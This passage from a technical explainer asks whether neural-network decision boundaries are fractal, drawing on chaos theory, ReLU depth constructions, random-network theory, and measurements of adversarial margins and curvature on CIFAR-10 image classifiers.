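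These scores have kinks, but a perfectly smooth score function can also have a fractal boundary. In *D-minimal expansions of the real field have the Cp zero set property*, Miller and Thamrongthanyalak recall a theorem attributed to Hassler Whitney that for every closed set, some infinitely differentiable function is zero exactly on that set. If the set is a fractal boundary, flattening the function near its zeros and making it positive in one class's region and negative in the other's gives a smooth score difference. However, they remark that the construction can produce a function with little connection to how the set arose. The theorem is therefore no evidence that training would find such a function.

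The bound also helps to explain confident errors. Suppose a change of L2 size 0.5 takes a network from 99% confidence in "cat" to 99% confidence in "guacamole". Before softmax, cat's score must start at least 4.6 above guacamole's and end at least 4.6 below it. The difference changes by at least 9.2 over a distance of 0.5, so L is at least 18. Such an error requires steep scores, whether or not the boundary is fractal. If L were 1, then at an input 0.5 from the boundary, the network would favour its top class over at least one other class by no more than 62 to 38. Many of the certified radii covered in "The margins that training and certificates provide" come from inequalities of this kind.

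### The share of points with a small margin

What a fractal boundary does change is the uncertainty exponent α, and with it how fast the share of points near the boundary shrinks with ε. With its constant factor C written out, the power law from the previous section is

f(ε) ≈ Cε^α.

Burfitt and colleagues use a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 for the volume within a distance ε of a smooth surface. To a first approximation, this volume is 2ε times the area of the surface, and curvature adds only terms in higher powers of ε. For a smooth boundary in a region of volume 1, C is therefore twice the area of the boundary inside the region.

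The area within a given tiny distance of the boundary can be as large as we like. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* compares a single disc with n smaller discs of the same total area. The small discs have √n times as much boundary, so with 10,000 of them, a hundred times as much area lies within that distance, but α is still 1.

A long smooth boundary and a fractal one can therefore have the same share of points within a given distance. The smooth boundary in the table below consists of 17 evenly spaced points that divide the interval from 0 to 1 into alternating classes. At ε = 0.02, it has the same share of points nearby as the boundary of the slope-5 map.

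| ε | 17 boundary points (α = 1) | Slope-5 map (α = 0.317) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 68% | 68% |
| 0.004 | 14% | 42% |
| 0.0008 | 2.7% | 26% |
| 0.00016 | 0.54% | 16% |

An attacker who can move a point by 0.02 succeeds equally often against both boundaries, so the first row alone doesn't show which one is fractal. Even a single flat boundary can be close to most points in a space of many dimensions, as "How smooth boundaries can lie close to almost every image" explains. For example, about 61% of random static images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are within 0.25 of the brightness classifier's boundary.

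Conversely, a fractal boundary can be confined to a small part of the interval. If we shrink the slope-5 pattern to a thousandth of its width, and let everything to its left go to minus infinity and everything to its right go to plus infinity, the exponent is still 0.317, but at least 99.8% of the interval is more than 0.0005 from the boundary.

If α is above zero, f(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does, so the set of points with zero margin has no volume. The formula needs a correction for "fat" fractals, which do have volume. Aguirre and colleagues give the example of repeatedly removing a piece from the middle of every remaining segment of an interval of length 1. The pieces have length 1/4 in the first step, 1/16 in the second, 1/64 in the third and so on. They add up to half the interval, so a fractal of length ½ remains. If it were a decision boundary, half of all points would be exact ties.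 Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1985) introduced a separate measure for fat fractals, the exterior dimension, and related it to the uncertainty exponent.

If α were very small for images, the share of inputs near a boundary would barely depend on the size of the perturbation. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) reports an exponent of about 0.07 for a boundary of the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example. For CIFAR-10 images, L2 perturbation sizes range from 0.004, the smallest change an image file can hold, to 55, the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. If the exponent were 0.07 over that whole range, the share of inputs near a boundary would only about double from the smallest size to the largest. With α = 1, it would grow about 14,000-fold, unless it reached 100% first.

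### Measuring the slope

Researchers measure α from the slope of a plot of ln f against ln ε. Adding more boundary of the same kind moves the line up without changing its slope. The slope can therefore distinguish between the two explanations, because it is 1 for a large amount of smooth boundary and below 1 for a fractal boundary.

The test works only while f is well below 100%. For the 17 boundary points, f rises from 68% at ε = 0.02 to 100% at 0.04. The slope between these distances is 0.56, which would suggest a strongly fractal boundary, although this one consists of isolated points. The CIFAR-10 margins from the opening section have the same problem. Their slope is about 0.83 between L2 sizes of 0.1 and 0.25, but f at 0.25 is so close to 100% that the slope is weak evidence of the boundary's dimension.

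Those figures are also margins of photographs, which are not spread evenly around the boundary. If every photograph were exactly 0.2 from a flat boundary, f would jump from zero to 100% at that distance. Measuring α requires points spread evenly over a region that the boundary crosses, with f measured at distances much smaller than the size of the region.

Imperfect attacks can also distort the slope. Burfitt and colleagues count a sampled point as close to the boundary only if an attack finds a different label within ε, so their estimates of the nearby volume are, in principle, lower bounds. If an attack misses the same fraction of close points at every distance, only C changes, but if it misses more of them at short distances, f falls too quickly as ε shrinks, which can make a fractal boundary look smoother than it is.

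The slope can also change with scale. *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations* compares a network to the function 100 sin(100x), which is smooth but looks jagged on an ordinary plot. Likewise, a boundary with fine folds can give a slope below 1 at distances above its cut-off scale and a slope of 1 at much smaller distances. Such a change in slope would support the idea that the learned boundary looks fractal at the scales an attacker uses but is smooth at finer scales.

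*A test for fractal boundaries based on the basin entropy* describes a method that needs only one scale. The method covers a picture with small discs, keeps those that contain more than one colour, and computes the entropy of each, which measures how evenly the colours are mixed. If the boundary is smooth, it looks almost straight inside a small disc, and the average entropy is 0.439. A different value means that the boundary has structure smaller than the disc. The method doesn't estimate α, and its reference value doesn't carry over directly to image space. In a ball of 3,072 dimensions, nearly all the volume is close to the middle in any given direction, so a flat boundary that passes even a tenth of the radius from the centre leaves almost the whole ball on one side. The test is more practical on flat two-dimensional slices.

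### Which classes are near, and how near

If a classifier's regions have the Wada property, every boundary point borders all the classes. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* says this makes prediction even harder than an ordinary fractal boundary does, because a small error could lead to any of several outcomes. This is true for points near the boundary, but the Wada property does not increase the number of points there.

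The basins of Newton's method for z³ = 1 have the Wada property, yet some points are arbitrarily far from the boundary. Every positive real starting point leads to the solution 1. Each step shrinks a large guess to about two thirds of its size, so the pattern of basins repeats outward, enlarged by a factor of about 1.5 each time. The region around the positive real axis that leads to 1 therefore widens farther out, and the margin, or distance to the boundary, grows along the axis.

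*Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* separates the effects of the number of outcomes and the amount of boundary. It starts with a Newton fractal for ten solutions and merges the basins one at a time until two remain. The boundary doesn't change, and neither does the slope of the line when basin entropy is plotted against box size. The line's height changes in proportion to the logarithm of the number of basins, so going from two outcomes to three adds more uncertainty than going from nine to ten.

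The Wada property implies that a targeted attack on an image x must move it the same minimum distance whichever wrong class is the target. Let b be the boundary point closest to x, at distance r(x). Every ball around b contains points from all the other classes, so each class can be reached at a distance of r(x) plus an arbitrarily small amount, and none can be closer than r(x). For CIFAR-10, all nine targeted distances would have to be equal. If the closest wrong class is 0.1 away and another is 0.3 away, the boundary doesn't have the Wada property, although it could still be fractal. Shamir and colleagues suggest that every class is close at once, which is a weaker claim because nine distances can all be small without being equal.

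### Why random noise is a weak test

Networks that fail under tiny adversarial changes often withstand much larger random ones. This doesn't rule out a boundary with folds in every direction, because random steps are an inefficient way to reach a boundary of any shape. A random step of length δ in N dimensions typically moves only about δ/√N along any one chosen direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, √N is about 55, so a random step must typically be about 55 times as long as an adversarial one to move equally far in the adversarial direction.

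Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a precise version. If a flat boundary passes at a distance ε from an image, and someone picks a random point from the ball of radius δ around the image, the point is on the other side of the boundary with probability at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(N/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise ten times as large as the margin, this is about one in ten million.

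The theorem is about a flat boundary, but the limit also holds for a fractal boundary that lies entirely behind such a flat surface, because a random step must cross the surface before it can reach another label. Stability under noise therefore does not show whether a boundary at a given distance is flat or fractal.

Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median pair, their attack fooled the network on about 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of these images. Changes up to twice the length of the successful attack altered the label at least once for 0.17% of the images. At five times the length the figure was 2.6%, and at ten times it was 41%. If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, the figure at ten times the length would be at most 0.02%. Either the attack often missed a shorter route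 to the boundary, or the boundary bends around the images so that noise can reach it in several directions, and neither explanation requires the boundary to be fractal.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a model in which the typical distance to the boundary approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, but random noise keeps changing labels at a steady rate. Real networks are stable under random noise, which suggests that their margins are small but not vanishing.

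Noise could also reveal a strongly fractal boundary if the inputs were spread evenly among its folds. Suppose the label depends on a single direction in image space, along which it follows the slope-5 pattern. A random step then acts like a step 55 times shorter in that direction. If α were 1, the random step would change labels about 55 times less often than the worst possible step of the same length, but with α = 0.317 it would do so only about 3.6 times less often, because so many points are extremely close to a fold. However, photographs could all lie in the wider gaps of the pattern, where noise would rarely reach a fold.

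### Flat, fractal, Wada and riddled boundaries compared

In the table, "off the boundary" means that an input has one clear top class.

| Boundary | Margin of a point off the boundary | Share of points within ε | Nearest other classes | Possible with continuous scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Positive | Shrinks in proportion to ε (α = 1) | Usually one | Yes |
| Fractal | Positive | Shrinks more slowly than ε (α below 1) | One or more | Yes |
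| Wada | Positive | Depends on α and C, not on the number of classes | All of them, at the same distance | Yes |
| Riddled | Zero for every point of the riddled class | Levels off above zero (α = 0) | At least one, at distance zero | No |

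## Whether the layers of a finite network can produce a fractal boundary

A deep network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. This resembles applying a map repeatedly, so if a map as simple as the slope-5 map has a fractal boundary, a deep network might have one too. In *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, Kent (2022) treats the layer number as time and the list of numbers that leaves each layer as the state. A layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights, adds constants (the biases), and applies an activation function to each result. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

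The comparison is imperfect. A network stops after a fixed number of layers, whereas a basin boundary becomes fractal only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Each layer also has its own weights, so the rule changes from step to step. Kent recovers a single rule by making the layer number part of the state, but that number always increases, so no state can recur. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) instead treats a classifier as a finite system with a different map at each layer. A network also assigns a label by comparing its scores after the last layer, whether or not it has reached an attractor and even if more layers would have changed the label.

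A network can imitate an iterated map even though its layers can each apply a different rule, since all the layers could happen to have the same weights. The network's fixed number of layers is a more important difference between the two.

### Stacking the slope-5 map

The slope-5 map fits into a ReLU layer:

T(x) = 5x − 10·ReLU(x − 0.3) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.7).

Below 0.3, both ReLU terms are zero and the slope is 5. Between 0.3 and 0.7, one term is active and the slope is −5. Above 0.7, both are active and the slope is 5 again. Since x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), four ReLU units are enough to compute T. A network that stacks ten of these layers and compares the final output with 1/2 has only 193 weights and biases.

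The boundary consists of the inputs for which the output is exactly 1/2. With one layer, these are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The map sends three inputs to each of those values, so two layers give nine boundary points, and n layers give 3ⁿ. Each boundary point is the centre of an interval that is still undecided after n steps.

| Layers | Boundary points | Smallest gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
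| 2 | 9 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.0000002 |

With ten layers, the cut-off scale is near 5⁻¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁷. One brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so four layers are enough to produce finer detail. When ε is well above the cut-off, the share of inputs within ε of the boundary is almost the same as for the true fractal. Well below the cut-off, the share is 2 × 59,049 × ε, so it shrinks in proportion to ε.

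An image classifier can have the same pattern. Suppose a first layer averages the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10-sized image, and the ten slope-5 layers process the average. The boundary is then a stack of 59,049 parallel flat sheets, the closest of which are about 0.00001 apart in L2 distance. The smallest change an image file can store is several hundred times larger, so an attacker working with image files could not tell this boundary from a fractal one.

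Researchers have long used such constructions to show why depth helps. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) stacks k copies of a single-peaked map to get 2ᵏ⁻¹ peaks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the number of parameters grows only linearly with the number of copies, while the number of straight pieces grows exponentially. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 59,048 units to match the ten-layer slope-5 network, because each unit can add only one bend.

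The construction also works in higher dimensions. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) consider sets in d dimensions that consist of r smaller copies of themselves, repeated over n levels. They prove that a ReLU network with 5dr units per layer and 2n + 1 layers can separate such a set from its surroundings, apart from a thin strip along the edge. Each block of layers folds the copies on top of one another, and the next block processes them all at once. The proof requires that the copies don't touch.

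### Why the boundary has dimension N − 1

The boundary of a finite ReLU network consists of finitely many flat pieces. Each unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network with M units has at most 2ᴹ on-off combinations, and each applies to a convex region with flat sides. Within such a region, the points where fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) form a flat piece of dimension N − 1, unless no point or every point satisfies the equation. A finite collection of these pieces also has dimension N − 1, so α = 1.

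*Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks via Topological Entropy* (2020) limits how much a network of a given size can fold its input. Topological entropy measures how fast the number of distinguishable paths grows with repeated applications of a map. For a ReLU network with l layers of at most m units, it cannot exceed l(1 + log₂ m), which is 30 for ten layers of four units. The stacked slope-5 network reaches 10·log₂ 3, or about 15.8, if we clip its output to [0, 1].

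Many other activation functions, including tanh, the logistic function and GELU, are analytic, which means that near every point they equal the sum of their Taylor series at that point. Sums and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so the difference between two class scores is also analytic. In one dimension, such a function can have only finitely many zeros in a closed interval, unless it is zero everywhere. If it had infinitely many, they would accumulate at some point, every term of the Taylor series at that point would be zero, and so the function would be zero everywhere. In N dimensions, a theorem by Stanisław Łojasiewicz implies that the zeros in any bounded region form finitely many smooth pieces of at most N − 1 dimensions. The smooth functions with fractal zero sets in "What a fractal boundary implies about nearby errors" are infinitely differentiable but not analytic.

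The exceptions are exact ties across a whole region. If two classes have the same bias in the last layer, and every ReLU unit that feeds them is off throughout an N-dimensional region, their scores are equal everywhere in that region. Such a tie has probability zero if the biases are drawn from a continuous distribution.

A trained finite network with standard activation functions therefore cannot have a literally fractal boundary. A finite network's boundary can still look fractal at the scales an attacker uses, as in the stacked slope-5 network, but training may not produce such a boundary.

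### Random networks with infinitely wide layers

With infinitely many units per layer, a boundary can be fractal after a finite number of layers. *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2025) proves this for networks with random weights, which networks usually have before training. The inputs are points on the d-dimensional unit sphere, the surface of a ball in d + 1 dimensions. The level set at u is the set of inputs for which the network's single output equals u. For a two-class network that compares its output with zero, the decision boundary is the level set at u = 0.

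As the layers get wider, the network's output approaches a Gaussian random field, a random function whose values at any chosen inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. Let t be the cosine of the angle between two inputs, which is 1 if they coincide. The correlation between their outputs is κ(t) after one layer, and after L layers it is κ applied L times, starting from t. This is an iterated map, but it acts on correlations between images rather than on the images themselves.

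The activation function determines κ. If t is a tiny amount s below 1, and κ(t) is below 1 by an amount proportional to s^β with β less than 1, the level sets are fractal. Take the step function, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. Without biases, it gives

κ(t) = 1 − arccos(t)/π,

which is about 1 − √(2s)/π close to t = 1, so β is 1/2. Each further layer applies the power β again. Di Lillo and colleagues prove that a network with L layers has level sets of dimension

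D = d − β^L.

The theorem uses Hausdorff dimension, which is closely related to box-counting dimension. It holds only with positive probability, because a random output may never equal u.

The uncertainty exponent here is α = β^L, since d takes the place of N. Within a distance ε of an input, the output of such a network typically varies by about ε^(β^L). The output can therefore reach u within that distance only if it is already within about ε^(β^L) of u, and the share of inputs for which this is true is proportional to ε^(β^L). Halving the uncertain share requires shrinking ε 4-fold with one layer of step functions, 16-fold with two, 256-fold with three, and about four billion-fold with five.

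For ReLU and smooth activations, the level sets have dimension d − 1. Their average size is

ω_{d−1} · κ′(1)^(L/2) · e^(−u²/2),

where ω_{d−1} is the size of the sphere's equator (a length if d is 2), κ′(1) is the slope of κ at t = 1, L is the number of layers and u is the level. For ReLU, κ′(1) is 1. The average decision boundary of a random, infinitely wide ReLU network is therefore exactly as large as the equator, at any depth.

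Other activations can make the boundary much longer without making it fractal. Di Lillo and colleagues also simulate the bump-shaped function e^(−ax²/2), for which κ′(1) is a²/(2a + 1). With a = 1, the boundary shrinks as layers are added. With a = 9, κ′(1) is about 4.3, so the average boundary roughly doubles with each layer and is about 1,400 times as long as the equator after ten layers, but α is still 1. In simulations on the ordinary sphere, the measured boundary kept getting longer as the pixels got smaller for step-function networks, but not for ReLU networks.

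The fractal result requires infinite width. A finite network of step functions outputs a constant value on each of finitely many regions, so its boundary is made of flat pieces. Step functions are also poorly suited to gradient-based training because their slope is zero almost everywhere.

### The remark about lazy training

Di Lillo and colleagues add that ReLU networks can have fractal level sets in the "lazy training regime", but leave the details to Di Lillo's doctoral thesis, then in preparation. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that in this regime, the weights of a very wide network stay close to their starting values throughout training, and a linear approximation around those values describes the network well. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes this regime as kernel regression with a nearly fixed kernel (a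 function that measures how similar two inputs are) and contrasts it with feature learning.

The kernel depends on the slope of the activation function, and ReLU's slope is a step function, which makes the remark plausible for a random function whose correlations follow this kernel. However, lazy training on a finite dataset adds to the starting function only a weighted copy of the kernel for each training image. For ReLU, each copy is smooth except at the training image and the opposite point of the sphere. Di Lillo and colleagues prove that the starting function is continuously differentiable, and adding finitely many such copies would not ordinarily make its boundary fractal. The remark may therefore have little bearing on networks trained on actual images.

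Later work has not settled the matter. *The Geometry of Random Neural Networks* (Marinucci, 2026) presents the results for random weights, and *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks* (2026) also covers random networks.

### What training does to the folds

Training may fail to find a folded boundary even if the network can represent it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz study data in which one class occupies a fractal pattern with finitely many levels and the other occupies the gaps. If most of the gap examples lie in the large gaps, a shallow network can label most of the data correctly. They prove for one family of such data that gradient-based training is likely to fail if most of the gap examples lie in the smallest gaps, even though a deep network with zero error exists. They conjecture that, in general, gradient-based training cannot learn a task that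 shallow networks cannot even approximate.

Rapid folding also requires large weights. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) limit the sum of the absolute values of the weights entering each hidden unit after the first layer to 1. If the size of the output weights is also limited, deep ReLU networks cannot oscillate rapidly along any direction, however many layers they have. In the stacked slope-5 network, this sum is 30 for each unit after the first layer. Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that the rapid oscillations in such examples come from rescaling that compounds across layers, not from repeating the activation function.

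*Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) gives a simple example of this. When a tent-shaped map with slopes of 2 and −2 is applied repeatedly, the number of oscillations grows exponentially. With slopes of 1 and −1, the map still folds the interval in half the first time, but applying it again changes nothing.

Measurements of small networks suggest that they fold much less than they could. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) counts how often hidden ReLU units switch on or off along a straight line between two inputs. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the inputs came from medical data on 569 breast tumours, with 30 measurements each. Before training, a line between a benign and a malignant case crossed about 71 switches on average, compared with a theoretical maximum of 4,224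 for a network of this size. The slope-5 network produces 59,048 bends with 40 units.

Training changed the counts in different directions:

| Line between | Change in switches after training |
|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | −24.1% |
| Two benign cases | −22.5% |
| A benign and a malignant case | +18.6% |
| Two random points unrelated to the data | −4.3% |

The averages cover ten data splits, with five networks for each. In networks with a third hidden layer, that layer changed most. Its switches fell by 48.5% between malignant cases and rose by 30.5% between the two classes.

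These switches are bends in the network's function, and most of them are not on the decision boundary, so a line can cross dozens of them and change label only once. The counts therefore indicate roughly how many bends are available to fold the boundary, not what shape it has. Training moved some of the switches from within the classes to the space between them, and the counts show no sign of exponential growth. However, Özkan and Hirsch tested only one dataset, and their networks and data were much smaller than those used in image classification.

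### How much trained layers amplify a perturbation

Chaotic maps enlarge small differences exponentially. If a difference grows in proportion to e^(λl) over l steps, λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. The slope-5 map multiplies small differences by five at each step, so its exponent is ln 5, or about 1.61.

Kent measured this growth in networks trained on Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of dish. For 32 photographs, Kent searched for small perturbations that would change the output of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, as much as possible. By the last layer, the perturbations had grown about 747-fold, which corresponds to an average exponent of 0.368 per layer.

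If deeper networks amplified differences at the same rate, a 152-layer network would enlarge them about 10²⁴-fold. To compare networks, Kent defines the susceptibility ratio as the change in the output divided by the change in the input, averaged geometrically over many photographs and perturbation sizes.

| Network | Layers | Susceptibility ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 18 | 781 |
| ResNet34 | 34 | 791 |
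| ResNet50 | 50 | 854 |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 893 |
| ResNet152 | 152 | 847 |

The total amplification hardly changes with depth, so the average exponent per layer falls to about 0.04 in the deepest network. In an iterated chaotic map, by contrast, every extra step multiplies the amplification again. One likely reason for the difference is that the blocks of a ResNet add a correction to their input instead of replacing it, so a deeper network can make smaller corrections in each block.

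Kent also built plain convolutional networks, which lack these additions. When the narrowest ones were untrained and given random noise, the ratio rose roughly exponentially with depth, from 0.75 at 2 layers to 109 at 32, though it dipped at 64. After they were trained and given photographs, it rose from 579 to 3,163 over the same range, which is closer to logarithmic growth. Even a trained two-layer network amplified perturbations several hundred times, so large amplification doesn't require many rounds of stretching and folding.

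The numbers also depend on how Kent measures distance. Kent divides the sum of squared changes by the number of values before taking the square root. The same sum therefore gives a larger distance over 101 output scores than over all the pixel values in a photograph. If the photographs had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, a 747-fold growth by this measure would be about 19-fold in ordinary L2 distance. The comparison between ResNets isn't affected, because the networks share the same input size and the same output size.

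Amplification does matter for vulnerability. Across the plain networks, the susceptibility ratio correlated at −0.911 with accuracy under attack at a perturbation size of 0.01. Kent also estimates a margin by dividing the distance in score space to a tie between the top two scores by this ratio. The estimate resembles the bound r(x) ≥ m/L, but it is not a guaranteed lower bound, because the ratio is an average and L is an upper limit. Kent acknowledges that it substantially overestimates the certified radius.

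### Why amplification doesn't reveal the boundary's shape

Two networks can amplify perturbations equally but have very different boundaries. The order-preserving map S(x) = 5x − 2 and the slope-5 map T both multiply small differences by five at every input, except at T's two bends, so ten layers of either multiply them by about ten million. But ten layers of S have one boundary point, at 0.5, while ten layers of T have 59,049. T has more because of its folds, which the Lyapunov exponent does not measure.

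Strong amplification doesn't imply a small margin either. At x = 0.25, the ten-layer version of T amplifies small changes ten million-fold, yet the nearest boundary point is 0.05 away. The output at 0.25 is about 488,000, so even at that rate x has to change by 0.05 to bring the output down to 1/2.

Panahi and colleagues prove a converse, that two classifiers with the same boundary can amplify perturbations very differently. They measure amplification with the finite-time maximum Lyapunov exponent, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which a tiny perturbation grows between the input and a chosen layer, divided by the number of layers in between. In one of their examples, the two classes are round Gaussian clouds of equal size, and the best boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. Let r be the distance from that surface, positive on one side and negative on the other.

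Two standard training objectives produce different scores for the same data. Minimising squared error gives the score tanh(sr/2), while minimising cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers, gives sr. The constant s depends on how far apart the clouds are and how much they spread. Both scores are zero only at r = 0, so they give the same boundary. The squared-error score is steepest at the boundary and about 14 times less steep at a distance of 4/s. The cross-entropy score is equally steep everywhere, so its exponent doesn't indicate where the boundary is.

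Hidden layers can amplify differences that have no effect on the network's score. In another example from Panahi and colleagues, a hidden layer computes two numbers, and the score uses only one of them. The hidden layer's amplification is 1.01 on the boundary and 2.04 at a distance of 1 from it. The part that affects the score falls from 1 to 0.42 over the same distance. A map of hidden amplification would therefore misplace the most sensitive region.

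With three classes, a boundary can even be a local minimum of amplification. Panahi and colleagues prove this for three equally spaced Gaussian clouds at boundary points where the two tied classes each have a probability between 1/3 and about 0.379. A small trained network showed the same pattern. They note that other researchers have found high exponents near the boundaries of trained classifiers, so the link often holds in practice. But it is not a general rule, so a high exponent is not evidence of a fractal boundary.

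### Rounding as another cut-off

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which limits the detail a real network can have. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. In the stacked slope-5 network, the smallest gap between boundary points falls below this spacing at 11 layers. The corresponding depth is 6 layers for 16-bit half-precision numbers and 24 for 64-bit numbers. Beyond that depth, the formula has boundary points too close together for any stored input to fall between them.

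Rounding inside the network has a similar effect. Each slope-5 layer multiplies both earlier rounding errors and changes in the input by five. An error after the first layer is therefore equivalent to moving the input by a fifth of that error, and errors in later layers are equivalent to smaller moves. Rounding blurs the boundary at roughly the scale of the number spacing and leaves coarser folds intact.

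The size of the blur also depends on the calculation. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* tested a flat boundary in 1,000 dimensions with 64-bit numbers. Changing only the order of the additions shifted the computed value by up to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, far more than the spacing of 64-bit numbers near 1. In 1,000 ordinary runs with the same input, the shift reached about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹. No order of additions changed the label beyond about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ from the boundary. The affected zone was wider at lower precision.

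Within that zone, the boundary is not a well-defined surface, so it makes little sense to ask for its dimension at smaller scales. But the zone is tiny compared with an adversarial perturbation. One brightness step is about 65,000 times the spacing of 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1, so the boundary could have a great deal of real folding at scales too fine for an image file to record.

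## The measured shape of decision boundaries around images

A finite network's decision boundary could have folds fine enough to look fractal to an attacker, and only measurements can show whether trained image networks have such folds. Researchers have measured how far the boundary is from an image in different directions, how sharply it bends, whether each class forms one connected region, and how much of the input space lies near the boundary. Most results suggest that the boundary is close to images but smooth, though most of the methods would not detect very fine folds.

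### Distances in many directions

Paiton and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They studied ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training.

For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. They then repeated the search, each time looking for the shortest one at right angles to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions. A space of 3,072 dimensions contains many more such directions, but the computation required limited the search.

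The table gives results for one pair of networks. Each entry is the number of images, out of 100, for which the attack reached the boundary within the given L2 distance.

| L2 distance | Ordinary training: 1st direction | 2nd | 10th | Adversarial training: 1st direction | 2nd | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 89 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
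| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 81 |

With ordinary training, the boundary usually lies within 0.25 of the image even along the tenth direction. Adversarial training raises the median margin from just over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1. At the larger distances, some label changes are no longer clear errors. For example, one image of a ship, perturbed by a distance of 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance.

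The boundary must bend around the image or consist of several pieces that lie on different sides of it. If it were a single flat surface, only the first direction in the table would reach it, because every direction at right angles to the shortest path would run parallel to the surface.

To search between these directions, Paiton and colleagues also picked 100 random directions in the subspace spanned by the first n and used a binary search to find the boundary along each one. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly but more slowly than n, with most of the growth in the first few dimensions. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between two of the directions than along them.

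For one image, ten repeated samplings in the full 50-dimensional subspace gave average distances with a mean of 0.0933 and a standard deviation of 0.0007. Since each average covers at most 100 directions, the individual distances typically varied by about 0.007 or less, under 8% of the mean.

Paiton and colleagues use these results to argue against two earlier ideas about adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the examples are isolated, and Paiton and colleagues attribute to Tao Yu and co-authors the idea that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. If an attack had found an isolated pocket or a thin spike, it would have failed in the surrounding directions. Instead, all the surrounding directions led to a wrong label at a similar distance.

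This is compatible with the stability of networks under random noise. The 50 directions span a small part of the 3,072-dimensional space, so the component of random noise within their subspace typically has only about 13% of the noise's total length. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that random perturbations rarely change the labels of unaltered images, and concludes that the boundary is close in only a few directions.

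The sampled distances are probably somewhat too low on average, because Paiton and colleagues dropped every direction in which the boundary lay outside the allowed pixel range, and distant boundaries are more likely to lie outside it. They dropped up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one.

The evidence for large subspaces also comes mainly from CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the attack found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images. MNIST margins were also larger, though about 98% of the digits were within a distance of 2 from the ordinary network's boundary.

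The attacks reached some wrong classes more often than others. Paiton and colleagues measured this mix by its entropy, which is highest when every class is equally common. For car images and the ordinary network, the entropy was 1.01, less than half of what an even spread over the nine wrong classes would give. If the boundary had the Wada property, all nine classes would meet at every crossing. The uneven mix is only weak evidence against this, because each crossing yields only one label and an attack might favour some classes even if all nine met there. Adversarial training made the mix more even for eight of the ten classes.

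### Curvature

The curvature of a curve at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there, so a straight line has curvature zero. A smooth boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, each in a different direction along the surface.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) computed the curvatures of the decision boundary at the points closest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The large majority of the curvatures were close to zero for both networks, so the boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few.

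The boundary curved in many of the same directions around different images. Fawzi and colleagues identified 200 of these directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary around other images also curved in the leading ones. Adversarial perturbations had about 60% of their length in the space spanned by these directions, compared with 25% for random noise. The network was also much more sensitive to noise within this space than outside it.

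Paiton and colleagues later measured curvature around 50 CIFAR-10 images, in ten adversarial directions per image. The boundary curved more sharply within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. It also curved more between a test image and an adversarial example than between two test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially in the adversarial directions. A smaller test on WideResNet-70-16, with ten images and eight directions, gave similar results.

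Paiton and colleagues also found errors in earlier curvature formulas. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, every principal curvature should be 1. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, which Fawzi and colleagues had also published in 2017, was off by about 150 on average. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may still have computed correct values for their own networks.

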